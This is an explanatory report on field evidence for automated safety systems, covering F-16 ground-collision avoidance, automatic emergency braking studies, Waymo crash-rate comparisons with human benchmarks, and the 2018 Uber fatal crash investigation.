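The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA also opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. An investigation is not a finding of fault, and one day of service is too little to estimate a crash rate.

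Avride's crashes are good evidence that an onboard supervisor doesn't guarantee safe testing, but they don't show that cars are as safe without one. Tesla's decision could be evidence that its system no longer needs a supervisor, but only if the company publishes what happened during takeovers and how far the cars drove in each mode. Both companies launched in Texas, where the rules are among the most permissive in the United States, according to The Next Web. The Avride investigation began because of crash reports, not because the company failed to meet a standard before deployment.

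### Small fleets and late hazards

The case for staging is that it limits how many crashes a fault can cause before the company responds. Suppose an undiscovered fault causes one serious crash every 2 million miles, and the company needs four weeks after the first crash to find the cause and withdraw the software. It can expect 0.2 further crashes in that time if its fleet drives 100,000 miles a week, and six if the fleet drives 3 million.

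But the small fleet takes 20 weeks on average to have its first crash. If the company adds thousands of cars after five weeks without a crash, the fault will probably appear in the large fleet. Staging limits the harm only if the fleet stays small long enough to encounter the hazard or the company can detect the fault from near misses.

Critics also object that early stages may not include the hazards of later ones. A car that stays on city streets will never encounter a freeway construction zone, however many miles it drives. California's rules partly address this by requiring test miles throughout the intended ODD and additional miles for each new road type. Even so, a car that drives 25,000 miles has only about a 2.5% chance of encountering a hazard that occurs once every million miles.

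Waymo's freeway service illustrates both a limit and a benefit of staged deployment. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company started the service in California in November 2025, paused it in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and resumed it in July. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after further incidents, and Waymo suspended freeway service in its other markets. Years of driving on city streets had not prepared the cars for freeway construction zones, and the first repair did not solve the problem. But Waymo says the latest construction-zone incidents on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and the rest of its service continued.

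Waymo has in effect returned to an earlier stage on freeways. It told CBS News that it would continue testing there with specialists behind the wheel (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and encounters measure this better than miles. The rule of three also applies to encounters. Handling 300 varied construction zones without an error would show with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 100. At that rate, a fleet that meets 1,000 construction zones a week could still have up to ten failures a week.

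## Field studies of single automatic safeguards in aircraft and cars

A driverless fleet's mileage tests all its layers at once, so the best field evidence about a single layer comes from two older safeguards: a system that pulls F-16 fighters away from the ground, and the automatic emergency braking now common in cars. Both have prevented crashes in everyday use. However, a human pilot or driver was in control in both cases, not a learned policy, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to driverless cars and robots.

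### How an F-16 avoids the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target. The US Air Force estimates that such crashes cause 75% of F-16 fatalities and 26% of aircraft losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In September 2014 the Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS).

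The F-16's collision-avoidance system combines a digital terrain map with the aircraft's position and velocity (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It does not override the main controller for as long as a recovery is still possible, like the backup in a Simplex design.

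The last safe moment depends on the dive. With invented numbers, suppose a jet is diving at 250 m/s, needs one second to roll upright, and then pulls up with a net acceleration of 4 g (39 m/s²). The height it loses is

speed × sin(dive angle) × roll time + (speed² ÷ acceleration) × (1 − cos(dive angle))

That comes to about 340 m in a 30-degree dive and about 1,010 m in a 60-degree dive. A simple alarm set at 1,010 m would protect the pilot in the steep dive but would interrupt the shallow one more than five seconds too early.

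Those seconds matter because fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose. The first save came during a steep strafing attack, and the system acted "at the very last possible second", an Air Force program manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Defence Blog says pilots can override the system, and they probably would have done so if it had interrupted every attack run.

### What the count of saves shows

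The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the aircraft saved.

These cases don't need a comparison group the way crash statistics do. When an aircraft dives with an unconscious pilot, engineers can calculate when it would have hit the ground, and the pilot's age or the squadron's habits hardly affect the answer. The remaining doubt is whether the pilot would have recovered in time. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science about two pilots who passed out over a Nevada range. The system took over at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. They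 probably woke too late to have saved themselves without the system, but the accounts don't prove it.

Taiwan's F-16s don't yet have Auto GCAS. In December 2025 a pilot passed out and his aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 feet, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). He came round after his wingman called him repeatedly, and he landed safely. If Auto GCAS had pulled the aircraft up at 6,500 feet, the incident might now count as a save, although the pilot recovered without it. Taiwan also lost pilots in 2020 and 2022 who passed out and didn't recover.

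A count of saves also leaves out the failures. The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98% of these ground collisions. By the rule of three, supporting that figure from saves alone would take about 150 saves without a failure, so it must rest mainly on other evidence. An automatic pull-up also cannot prevent some crashes, such as those caused by the loss of an engine. Republic World's *US F-16 Fighting Falcon Crashes In Michigan* reports that an F-16 crashed in Michigan in September 2026 after a suspected bird strike knocked out its engine.

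Published accounts contain much less information about nuisance activations, in which the system pulls up unnecessarily. Fighter Sweep interviewed current and former F-16 pilots and found none who disliked the system. That suggests needless pull-ups are rare, but it is much weaker evidence than a measured rate per flight hour.

Flight hours would also let researchers compare crash rates. The Air Force had 34 F-16 ground collisions between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to DefenceTalk. That is 2.6 collisions a year, compared with about one credited save a year since 2014. The number of F-16s, their missions and pilots' training have all changed, so the gap doesn't mean that the system misses most emergencies. The US Navy is about to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers (Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*). If it published flight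 hours and ground collisions for aircraft with and without the system, researchers could compare the two groups over the same years, which could provide better evidence.

### Comparing cars with and without emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects a likely collision ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't. Because millions of cars have it, researchers can compare crash rates between cars with and without AEB instead of judging one rescue at a time. They have to account for differences in exposure, because cars with AEB may be driven more or less than cars without it. They also have to account for confounding, because cars with AEB may be newer or have more careful owners, and either could lower their crash rate regardless of AEB.

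The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) used odometer readings for small SUVs and pickup trucks from nine manufacturers to test two ways of accounting for exposure.

| | With AEB | Without AEB |
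|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 66.8 billion | 23.7 billion |
| Crashes in which the vehicle hit the one ahead | 6,104 | 5,213 |
| Crashes in which another vehicle hit it from behind | 25,925 | 10,502 |

Vehicles with AEB had 58% fewer crashes of the first kind per mile. After PARTS adjusted for model year, calendar year, state and fleet ownership, the reduction was 50%, so some of the raw difference came from confounding.

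Most crash studies have no mileage data. They use a control crash instead, one that the safeguard shouldn't affect but that becomes more common the more a vehicle is driven. PARTS uses being hit from behind:

reduction = 1 − (6,104 ÷ 25,925) ÷ (5,213 ÷ 10,502) = 53%

With the same adjustments this falls to 48%, close to the result from mileage. The control isn't perfect, because vehicles with AEB were also hit from behind 6% less often per mile. The control-crash method slightly understates AEB's benefit if AEB caused this difference, while the mileage method overstates it if the owners drove in safer places. Either way, the lower rate counts against the worry that sudden automatic braking gets many cars hit from behind.

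PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) applied the control-crash method to a much larger dataset. It matched the equipment records of 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states and also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, alcohol, weather and speed limit. Few recent cars lack AEB, so for model years from 2020 PARTS estimated how much safer new cars would have become without it and subtracted that improvement. The table gives the reductions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

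| Safeguard | Crash it should prevent | All crashes studied | Fatal or serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian AEB | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
| Lane departure warning | Leaving the road | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | No clear effect |
| Warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | No clear effect |
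| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Leaving the road | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

The AEB result is strong evidence that a last-moment safeguard reduces real crashes, and the estimated benefit rose from 45.5% in model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% in 2021–2023. The result doesn't quite isolate one layer, because every car with AEB in the study also had a forward collision warning, and some of the benefit may come from drivers braking in response to the warning. PARTS also knew only whether a car was built with AEB, not whether the driver had left it on.

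The lane results are a rare field test of adding one safeguard to another. Automatic steering seems to help more than a warning alone, but adding lane centring to lane keeping made no measurable difference across all crashes. Drivers often turn lane systems off, which may hide some of the benefit.

### Pedestrians and darkness

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found a much larger effect for pedestrian AEB than PARTS did. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer with injuries. To limit confounding, the underlying study, *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, by Jessica Cicchino of IIHS, compared cars of the same model with and without the optional system. It measured exposure by insured vehicle years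 and by a control crash. Buyers who pay extra for a safety option may still be more careful drivers.

It isn't clear why the two estimates differ so much. PARTS counted cyclists and people on scooters as well as pedestrians, and a system that recognises pedestrians may miss the other two groups. The two studies also covered different models and years. Crash severity probably doesn't explain the gap, because PARTS counted only crashes with at least a possible injury, and IIHS found its larger effect in injury crashes too. A developer who cites a benefit for pedestrian AEB should give both figures.

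The IIHS result also depends heavily on light. The system cut the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32% in daylight and 33% on lit roads at night, but made no difference on unlit roads at night or on roads with speed limits above 50 mph (Streetsblog USA, 2022). More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). PARTS didn't find that lighting changed the effect of pedestrian AEB, but its data included far fewer pedestrian crashes than rear-end crashes, so it could easily have missed a difference.

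The latest systems still failed to detect an adult-sized dummy about 40% of the time after dark in tests by the motoring organisation AAA, according to Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025). Darkness can lead to a common-cause failure because it makes a pedestrian harder to see for both the driver and the camera that should catch the driver's mistake.

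### Would a learned policy benefit as much?

The physics of a last-moment safeguard is the same whether a person or an AI is in control. Auto GCAS acts on position, speed and terrain, and it already protects against pilot failures as different as distraction, overload and unconsciousness. A learned policy that dived at a mountain would need the same pull-up at the same height. A developer could also make sure the safeguard is always on, whereas drivers in the PARTS study may have turned theirs off, so the benefit might be larger.

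The measured percentages are much harder to transfer, because they depend on the mistakes the main controller makes. AEB's benefit already varies among human drivers. It prevented 52.3% of rear-end crashes for drivers under 25 but only 35.3% for those aged 75 and over, according to earlier PARTS results in the group's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026). The same report finds more AEB-equipped cars than expected among rear-end crashes on ice, snow and curves. Differences in the cars people buy and where they drive may explain part of this, but a neural network could differ from a human driver far more than a young driver differs from an old one.

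A learned policy could fail more often than human drivers. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 rear-end crashes over some distance without AEB, and AEB prevents 49 of them. If a poor policy would cause 1,000 over the same distance and AEB prevented the same share, 510 would remain, about five times as many as the human drivers would cause without AEB.

Another reason a good policy might gain little from AEB is that the same camera fault can affect both. Suppose the policy would cause only 20 crashes without AEB, and in 15 of them a camera fault prevents both systems from detecting the vehicle ahead. If AEB prevents 49% of the other five, it prevents about 2.5 crashes, or 12% of the total. AEB is much better suited to helping distracted drivers, because its camera can work perfectly while they look at their phones.

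Auto GCAS has an advantage here that few robots share. A pilot relies largely on eyesight and balance, while the system uses navigation data and a stored map of mountains, which don't move. The warehouse robot has to deal with pallets that can move after they are mapped. The independence of Auto GCAS still has limits. A former Taiwanese F-16 instructor told NOWnews that the system wouldn't work if the aircraft's mission computer failed, because it depends on that computer's data. If a learned policy used the same computer, one failure would cut off the policy's data and disable its safeguard.

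After the rescue, the two pilots over Nevada were awake and could fly home, but a learned policy that regains control with the same sensor fault may head for the same obstacle again. The machine therefore needs a fallback that prevents the policy from regaining control until someone has found the fault. The policy and the safeguard can also issue conflicting braking commands. Uber avoided that problem by switching off the factory emergency braking on its test cars whenever its own software was driving, which removed a layer of protection.

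The field evidence therefore supports fitting a last-moment safeguard, especially one with its own sensors, to a machine with a learned policy. It doesn't justify using the 49% figure for automatic emergency braking in that machine's safety case.

### What a field study of a robot safeguard would need

A comparable study of the warehouse robot's stopping-distance filter would need identical robots with the same policy, some with the filter on and some with it off. Randomly assigning the filter setting for each shift would remove the confounding that PARTS had to adjust for. The robots could work in aisles closed to people, where a failure would damage only a pallet. Unlike PARTS, the researchers could record at every moment whether the filter was on, and test it separately from any warning to staff.

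The researchers would also need a good measure of exposure. Operating hours are a poor measure if some robots spend the night in empty aisles, so the researchers should also count encounters with obstacles. To check the comparison, they could track an event that the filter shouldn't affect, such as a forklift hitting a parked robot. If these collisions aren't equally common with the filter on and off, the two groups are probably working in different conditions.

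For each intervention, a separate sensor, such as a ceiling camera, should record whether there really was an obstacle and whether the robot could still have stopped without help. Besides saves, researchers could then count needless interventions and collisions the filter failed to prevent, both of which are missing from the F-16 record. They should also report the results by cause, since a filter may catch every case of excessive speed but miss every case of a blocked camera.

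If the filter halves collisions, the study would need about 70 collisions across both groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one collision per 10,000 robot-hours without the filter, each group would need about 450,000 hours. That would take seven and a half months for 200 robots, split evenly between the groups and working 20 hours a day. The developer would have to keep the same policy throughout or analyse each version separately, with fewer collisions in each analysis.

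## Crash rates of driverless fleets

Waymo's driverless fleet, which operates under a complete assurance stack, has now driven far enough for researchers to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, it had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta.

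### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers adjusted for comparison with the fleet:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

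The figures cover crashes in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance, and 55 more that caused a serious injury or a death. The second number implies that Waymo had three such serious crashes, compared with 58 expected from the human benchmark. The gap is too large to be luck, even though three is a small count. If the fleet's long-run average over that distance were 8.8 serious crashes, the top of the 95% confidence interval, its rate would still be 85% below the benchmark.

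### How the benchmark is built

Waymo takes human drivers' crashes from police reports and their mileage from state records for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets, because its own freeway mileage is still too small for a comparison.

It then adjusts for location, since a fleet that drives mostly downtown faces more risk than one in the suburbs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 elsewhere, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their city average is 3.2. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is (0.7 × 8) + (0.3 × 2) = 6.2, almost twice as high. Waymo does this calculation with small squares on a map. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage is an annual average.

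The third adjustment is for crashes that are never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate. Without this correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% below it instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a fleet's record counts only the fleet's own cars. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its fleet and human drivers.

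*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, applied this method to 56.7 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 96% fewer at intersections. The latest figures, which run through June 2026 and cover nearly five times the distance, are similar at 93%, 86% and 96%. Peer reviewers have examined the method but not these newer figures.

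### The IIHS recount

IIHS, the American insurers' research body, made an independent comparison using a different method. Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025, the order covered almost any contact, and one report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers don't call the police about such scrapes, so a raw count would make driverless cars look misleadingly bad.

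In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read crash reports to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They reduced 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents. They then excluded events that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or occurred under manual control, along with two that had no usable description, which left 736. They always counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but usually didn't if the only sign of injury was a person who complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they did.

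Of the 736 crashes, 159 were judged reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which drove about 50 million miles in that period. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). For injury crashes, the Waymo rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49.

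Waymo's driverless crash rate is clearly below the human one, but how far below depends heavily on judgement, because the researchers excluded 308 of its driverless crashes as too minor. Matching the human rate would take about 203 crashes, so the researchers would have to be wrong about 139 of the 308. An error that large is hard to believe, but smaller ones are possible. Across all companies, the reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged not reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the definite ones. If those percentages hold for Waymo, about 83 of its driverless crashes involved the police, and counting those instead would give a rate about 59% below the human one. Counting only the 25 crashes that the researchers were sure about would put it 88% below.

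### Why the cities differ

Breaking the results down by city gives a less uniform picture. The table shows crashes per million miles for Waymo and for human drivers.

| City | Teoh and colleagues: reportable crashes | Teoh and colleagues: injury crashes | Waymo: injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 and 4.63 (76% lower) | 0.25 and 1.33 (81% lower) | 0.56 and 1.95 (71% lower) |
| San Francisco | 1.56 and 2.40 (35% lower) | 0.31 and 1.27 (76% lower) | 0.67 and 6.71 (90% lower) |
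| Los Angeles | 1.16 and 4.01 (71% lower) | 0.39 and 1.73 (77% lower) | 0.86 and 2.49 (65% lower) |
| Austin | 3.60 and 3.48 (4% higher) | 0 and 1.42 | 0.52 and 3.25 (84% lower) |

The Austin result in the first column is too uncertain to show whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers. It comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, where the human rate would predict 1.9, so Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its injury rate there is now well below its benchmark.

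The San Francisco result deserves more weight because it rests on 25 crashes in 16 million miles. The human crash data probably explain part of why Waymo looks worse there. In the San Francisco area, 53% of the human crashes in police files involved an injury or death, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Phoenix's share is lower partly because Arizona requires a police report for $300 of damage, while California's threshold is $1,000, but many minor crashes around San Francisco also seem to be missing from the files. Teoh and colleagues applied one standard to Waymo's crashes everywhere, so Waymo looks worse where human drivers report less. Among injury crashes, which are harder to leave out, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco rises from 35% to 76%.

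The rest of the gap comes mainly from the two benchmarks. Waymo's figure for injury crashes by human drivers in San Francisco is more than five times the IIHS figure. Without the 32% correction, it falls from 6.71 to about 4.6, which is still 3.6 times as high. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo's cars drove roughly within San Francisco at the time. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets its cars use most. This is the better match, but it requires good estimates of how much people drive in each small area. A benchmark for a broad area, like IIHS's, is easier for an outsider to check.

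In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's method gives the company a smaller advantage than IIHS found, probably because Waymo counts every alleged injury, including many that IIHS would have judged too slight to report.

According to official mileage data, human driving apparently rose by 29% in the San Francisco area and fell by 18% in Phoenix between 2023 and 2024, while the number of crashes hardly changed. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in state reporting, but found that it didn't affect their conclusions. Waymo's crash rate is also 67% lower than the human rate after accounting for the mix of cities. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's mileage there gives 192 expected crashes, compared with the 64 that Waymo had.

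### Can we trust the company's data?

IIHS counted Waymo's crashes independently but used mileage supplied by Waymo, which no federal rule requires companies to report. If Waymo exaggerated its mileage, both the IIHS comparison and Waymo's own comparison of injury crashes would make its crash rate look too low. But to hide a crash rate equal to that of human drivers, Waymo would need to have overstated its mileage by a factor of 3.2 in the IIHS comparison, or 5.6 in its own. An audit would still be worthwhile because every claim about these rates depends on mileage.

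Companies also write the crash reports. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had an AI model read the descriptions and decide which vehicle hit which. The recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model concluded this in only 7 of them. Jang attributes the gap to how operators describe the crashes. IIHS's human researchers may be harder to mislead, but they used the same descriptions to find that Waymo rear-ends other vehicles 91% less often, and that finding rests on only two crashes.

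That finding does hold in a check that uses the recorded contact points and no mileage. Among the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars from all companies, Jang found about 12 in which the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead for every 100 in which another vehicle hit it from behind. For human-driven vehicles, the two numbers are equal. The check resembles the control-crash method in the automatic emergency braking studies and has the same weakness. If driverless cars brake so abruptly that others run into them, the second number goes up and the cars look better than they are.

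### Old cars, impaired drivers and professionals

The human benchmark includes drunk drivers, drivers who are texting and drivers of 20-year-old cars. Critics say a new car full of sensors ought to beat that average, and that it would be fairer to compare driverless cars with people driving new cars.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than drivers in general. Compared with the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so having newer cars explains very little of the difference. The insurer Swiss Re led the claims analysis with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

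Waymo can't be compared in the same way with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. If removing every impaired or distracted driver cut the human rate for injury crashes in half, to about 1.89 per million miles, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 65% lower. Teoh and colleagues regard both comparisons as legitimate. The average driver is the right benchmark for judging how Waymo's arrival affects a city's roads, and an attentive driver is a better one for judging how well the car drives.

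Taxi and ride-hail drivers are a third possible benchmark, since robotaxis would replace them. A July 2026 report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans found that Waymo had about 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than New York's for-hire vehicles, according to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*. But Waymo's rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 1.5 times that of the for-hire vehicles, Gothamist reports. Miller (2026), who writes a transport newsletter, says the claim about severe crashes is wrong.

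The 1.5 figure is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. If it rests on about three Waymo crashes, as Waymo's count suggests, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4. It also compares Waymo's driving in other cities with for-hire driving in New York. The researchers say that Waymo hasn't driven enough to show that it is safer than these drivers, which is fair, but there is also too little data to show that it is more dangerous. A good test would compare robotaxis with professional drivers on the same streets, and Waymo says no public data exist for that.

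### Empty cars

A robotaxi driving to a pickup has no occupants who could be injured in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Of the crashes with an empty car, 19% had an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 45% of those with an occupied one. Jang, who studied driverless cars from all companies, found that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone.

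If the 31 empty cars had carried people, and their crashes had caused injuries as often as those of the occupied cars, the number of injury or unknown outcomes would have risen from 21 to about 29. This rough adjustment would shrink Waymo's advantage on that measure from 75% to 66%, and empty seats would not explain the remaining advantage. Waymo also points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. Empty seats also do not easily explain the 93% drop in injury crashes with pedestrians.

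### What an average can hide

A fleet could prevent a hundred familiar crashes and cause ten of a kind that human drivers never have, and the total would show only the improvement. Results by crash type help to check for this. Through June 2026, Waymo's injury crashes compare with the benchmark as follows:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
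| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 |

A drop in intersection crashes accounts for almost half of the total reduction. Front-to-rear crashes have fallen by only 48% and now make up almost half of the remaining crashes. In most of these, another driver probably runs into the Waymo car, as happened in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes in the IIHS study.

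Driverless cars do no worse than human drivers in any category in the table, but they crash in unusual ways. Jang found that when two vehicles going the same way sideswiped each other, the driverless car was standing still in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for a human-driven vehicle in the same position. The stopped car may have acted sensibly and been scraped by a passing driver, or it may have stopped where nobody expected it to. The crash category doesn't distinguish between the two.

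Some driving errors don't affect these rates. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers also exclude vehicles that weren't touched. If a cyclist swerves around a badly stopped robotaxi and is hit by a truck, the crash isn't included in Waymo's rate. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had recently entered freeway construction zones. The company says these entries caused no collisions, so they would not have raised its crash rate either.

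Averages can also hide a bad software release. Waymo pools all its rider-only miles, at least a third of them from the first half of 2026. Suppose one release had driven 5 million miles with the same injury rate as human drivers. It would have caused about 16 extra injury crashes, but the overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.73. Waymo pools the miles because smaller groups give less certain results, but this makes the overall rate a better description of the fleet's history than of its current software.

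The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects instead that nobody has enough data on deaths. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, he says Waymo will have to drive a billion miles before we know how fatalities turn out. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough for a statistical result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. IIHS found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles it studied, but human drivers would have had only about one, so a clean record was quite likely even if Waymo were no safer. The fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it isn't proof, because a rare new kind of error could be unusually lethal.

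### Other fleets

Waymo is the only company that publishes enough driverless mileage for this kind of comparison. IIHS classified 50 crashes involving Cruise's cars and 10 involving cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, as reportable or possibly reportable, but it couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company. Tesla's crash reports also come without enough mileage data to calculate a rate.

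The limited evidence suggests that crash rates differ between fleets. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise using mileage they had reported to a California regulator, about one million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. Cruise had the higher crash rate in San Francisco. Jang's method doesn't need mileage, so it can include every company, but at most 121 of the 576 driverless crashes in his comparison came from companies other than Waymo. A developer who cites "the safety record of driverless cars" is therefore citing mostly Waymo's record, and should explain why it applies to a different system.

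Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage reports by month, location and type of operation, so that researchers can assess every fleet. They also warn that reading every crash report by hand will soon be impractical. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the present system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

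### Which layer made the difference?

Waymo attributes the 96% fall in injury crashes at intersections largely to its Driver's ability to detect vehicles running red lights and respond to them. To do that, the car has to detect the other vehicle, predict that it won't stop, choose to brake or wait, and pass that choice through the onboard validation layer. Waymo's explanation is plausible, but it covers the whole car, so we can't tell from it whether the validation layer ever had to correct the learned policy.

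Several things besides the safeguards could lower the crash rate. No one is driving drunk or looking at a phone, and Waymo designs the car to follow the speed limit. These differences alone could explain much of the gap between the 72 single-vehicle injury crashes expected and the 2 that occurred. Staff can also give the car information remotely in confusing situations. Comparing Waymo with Cruise doesn't isolate the effect of the safeguards either, because the two fleets drove largely in different places and years, with different software.

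Waymo's fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, but the company publishes no estimate of the rate its learned policy would have without the constraints and monitoring around it. If that rate were 0.70, the safeguards would have prevented about 8 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. If it were 20, they would have prevented more than 5,000.

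## Crash investigations and recalls where several safeguards failed

A fleet's crash rate reflects the whole car, but investigators can trace one failure through the stack to see what each layer did. The most useful cases are two crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, and a series of faults in Waymo's cars in 2025 and 2026. Federal investigators wrote the main account of the Uber crash. Most of the Waymo faults are explained in recall reports that Waymo wrote, which makes those accounts less independent.

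### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

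The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 m away and travelling at about 45 mph. Firm braking at 7 m/s² stops a car from that speed in about 29 m, so it had more than enough room to stop.

The car lost most of that time in the prediction layer. The software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. Each new label reset the tracking, according to *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, so the system didn't detect that she was moving into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to swerve around her as if she were a stationary obstacle. A simpler tracker that ignored labels might have done better. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers almost 6 m in four seconds, and the tracker could have used that movement to predict where she was going.

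The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent and that the braking it was allowed to use couldn't prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and relied on the human operator to take over. The NTSB found that this design made testing on public roads more dangerous. The car was then travelling at about 40 mph, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 11 mph, or about 22 mph if the brakes had taken 0.3 s to respond.

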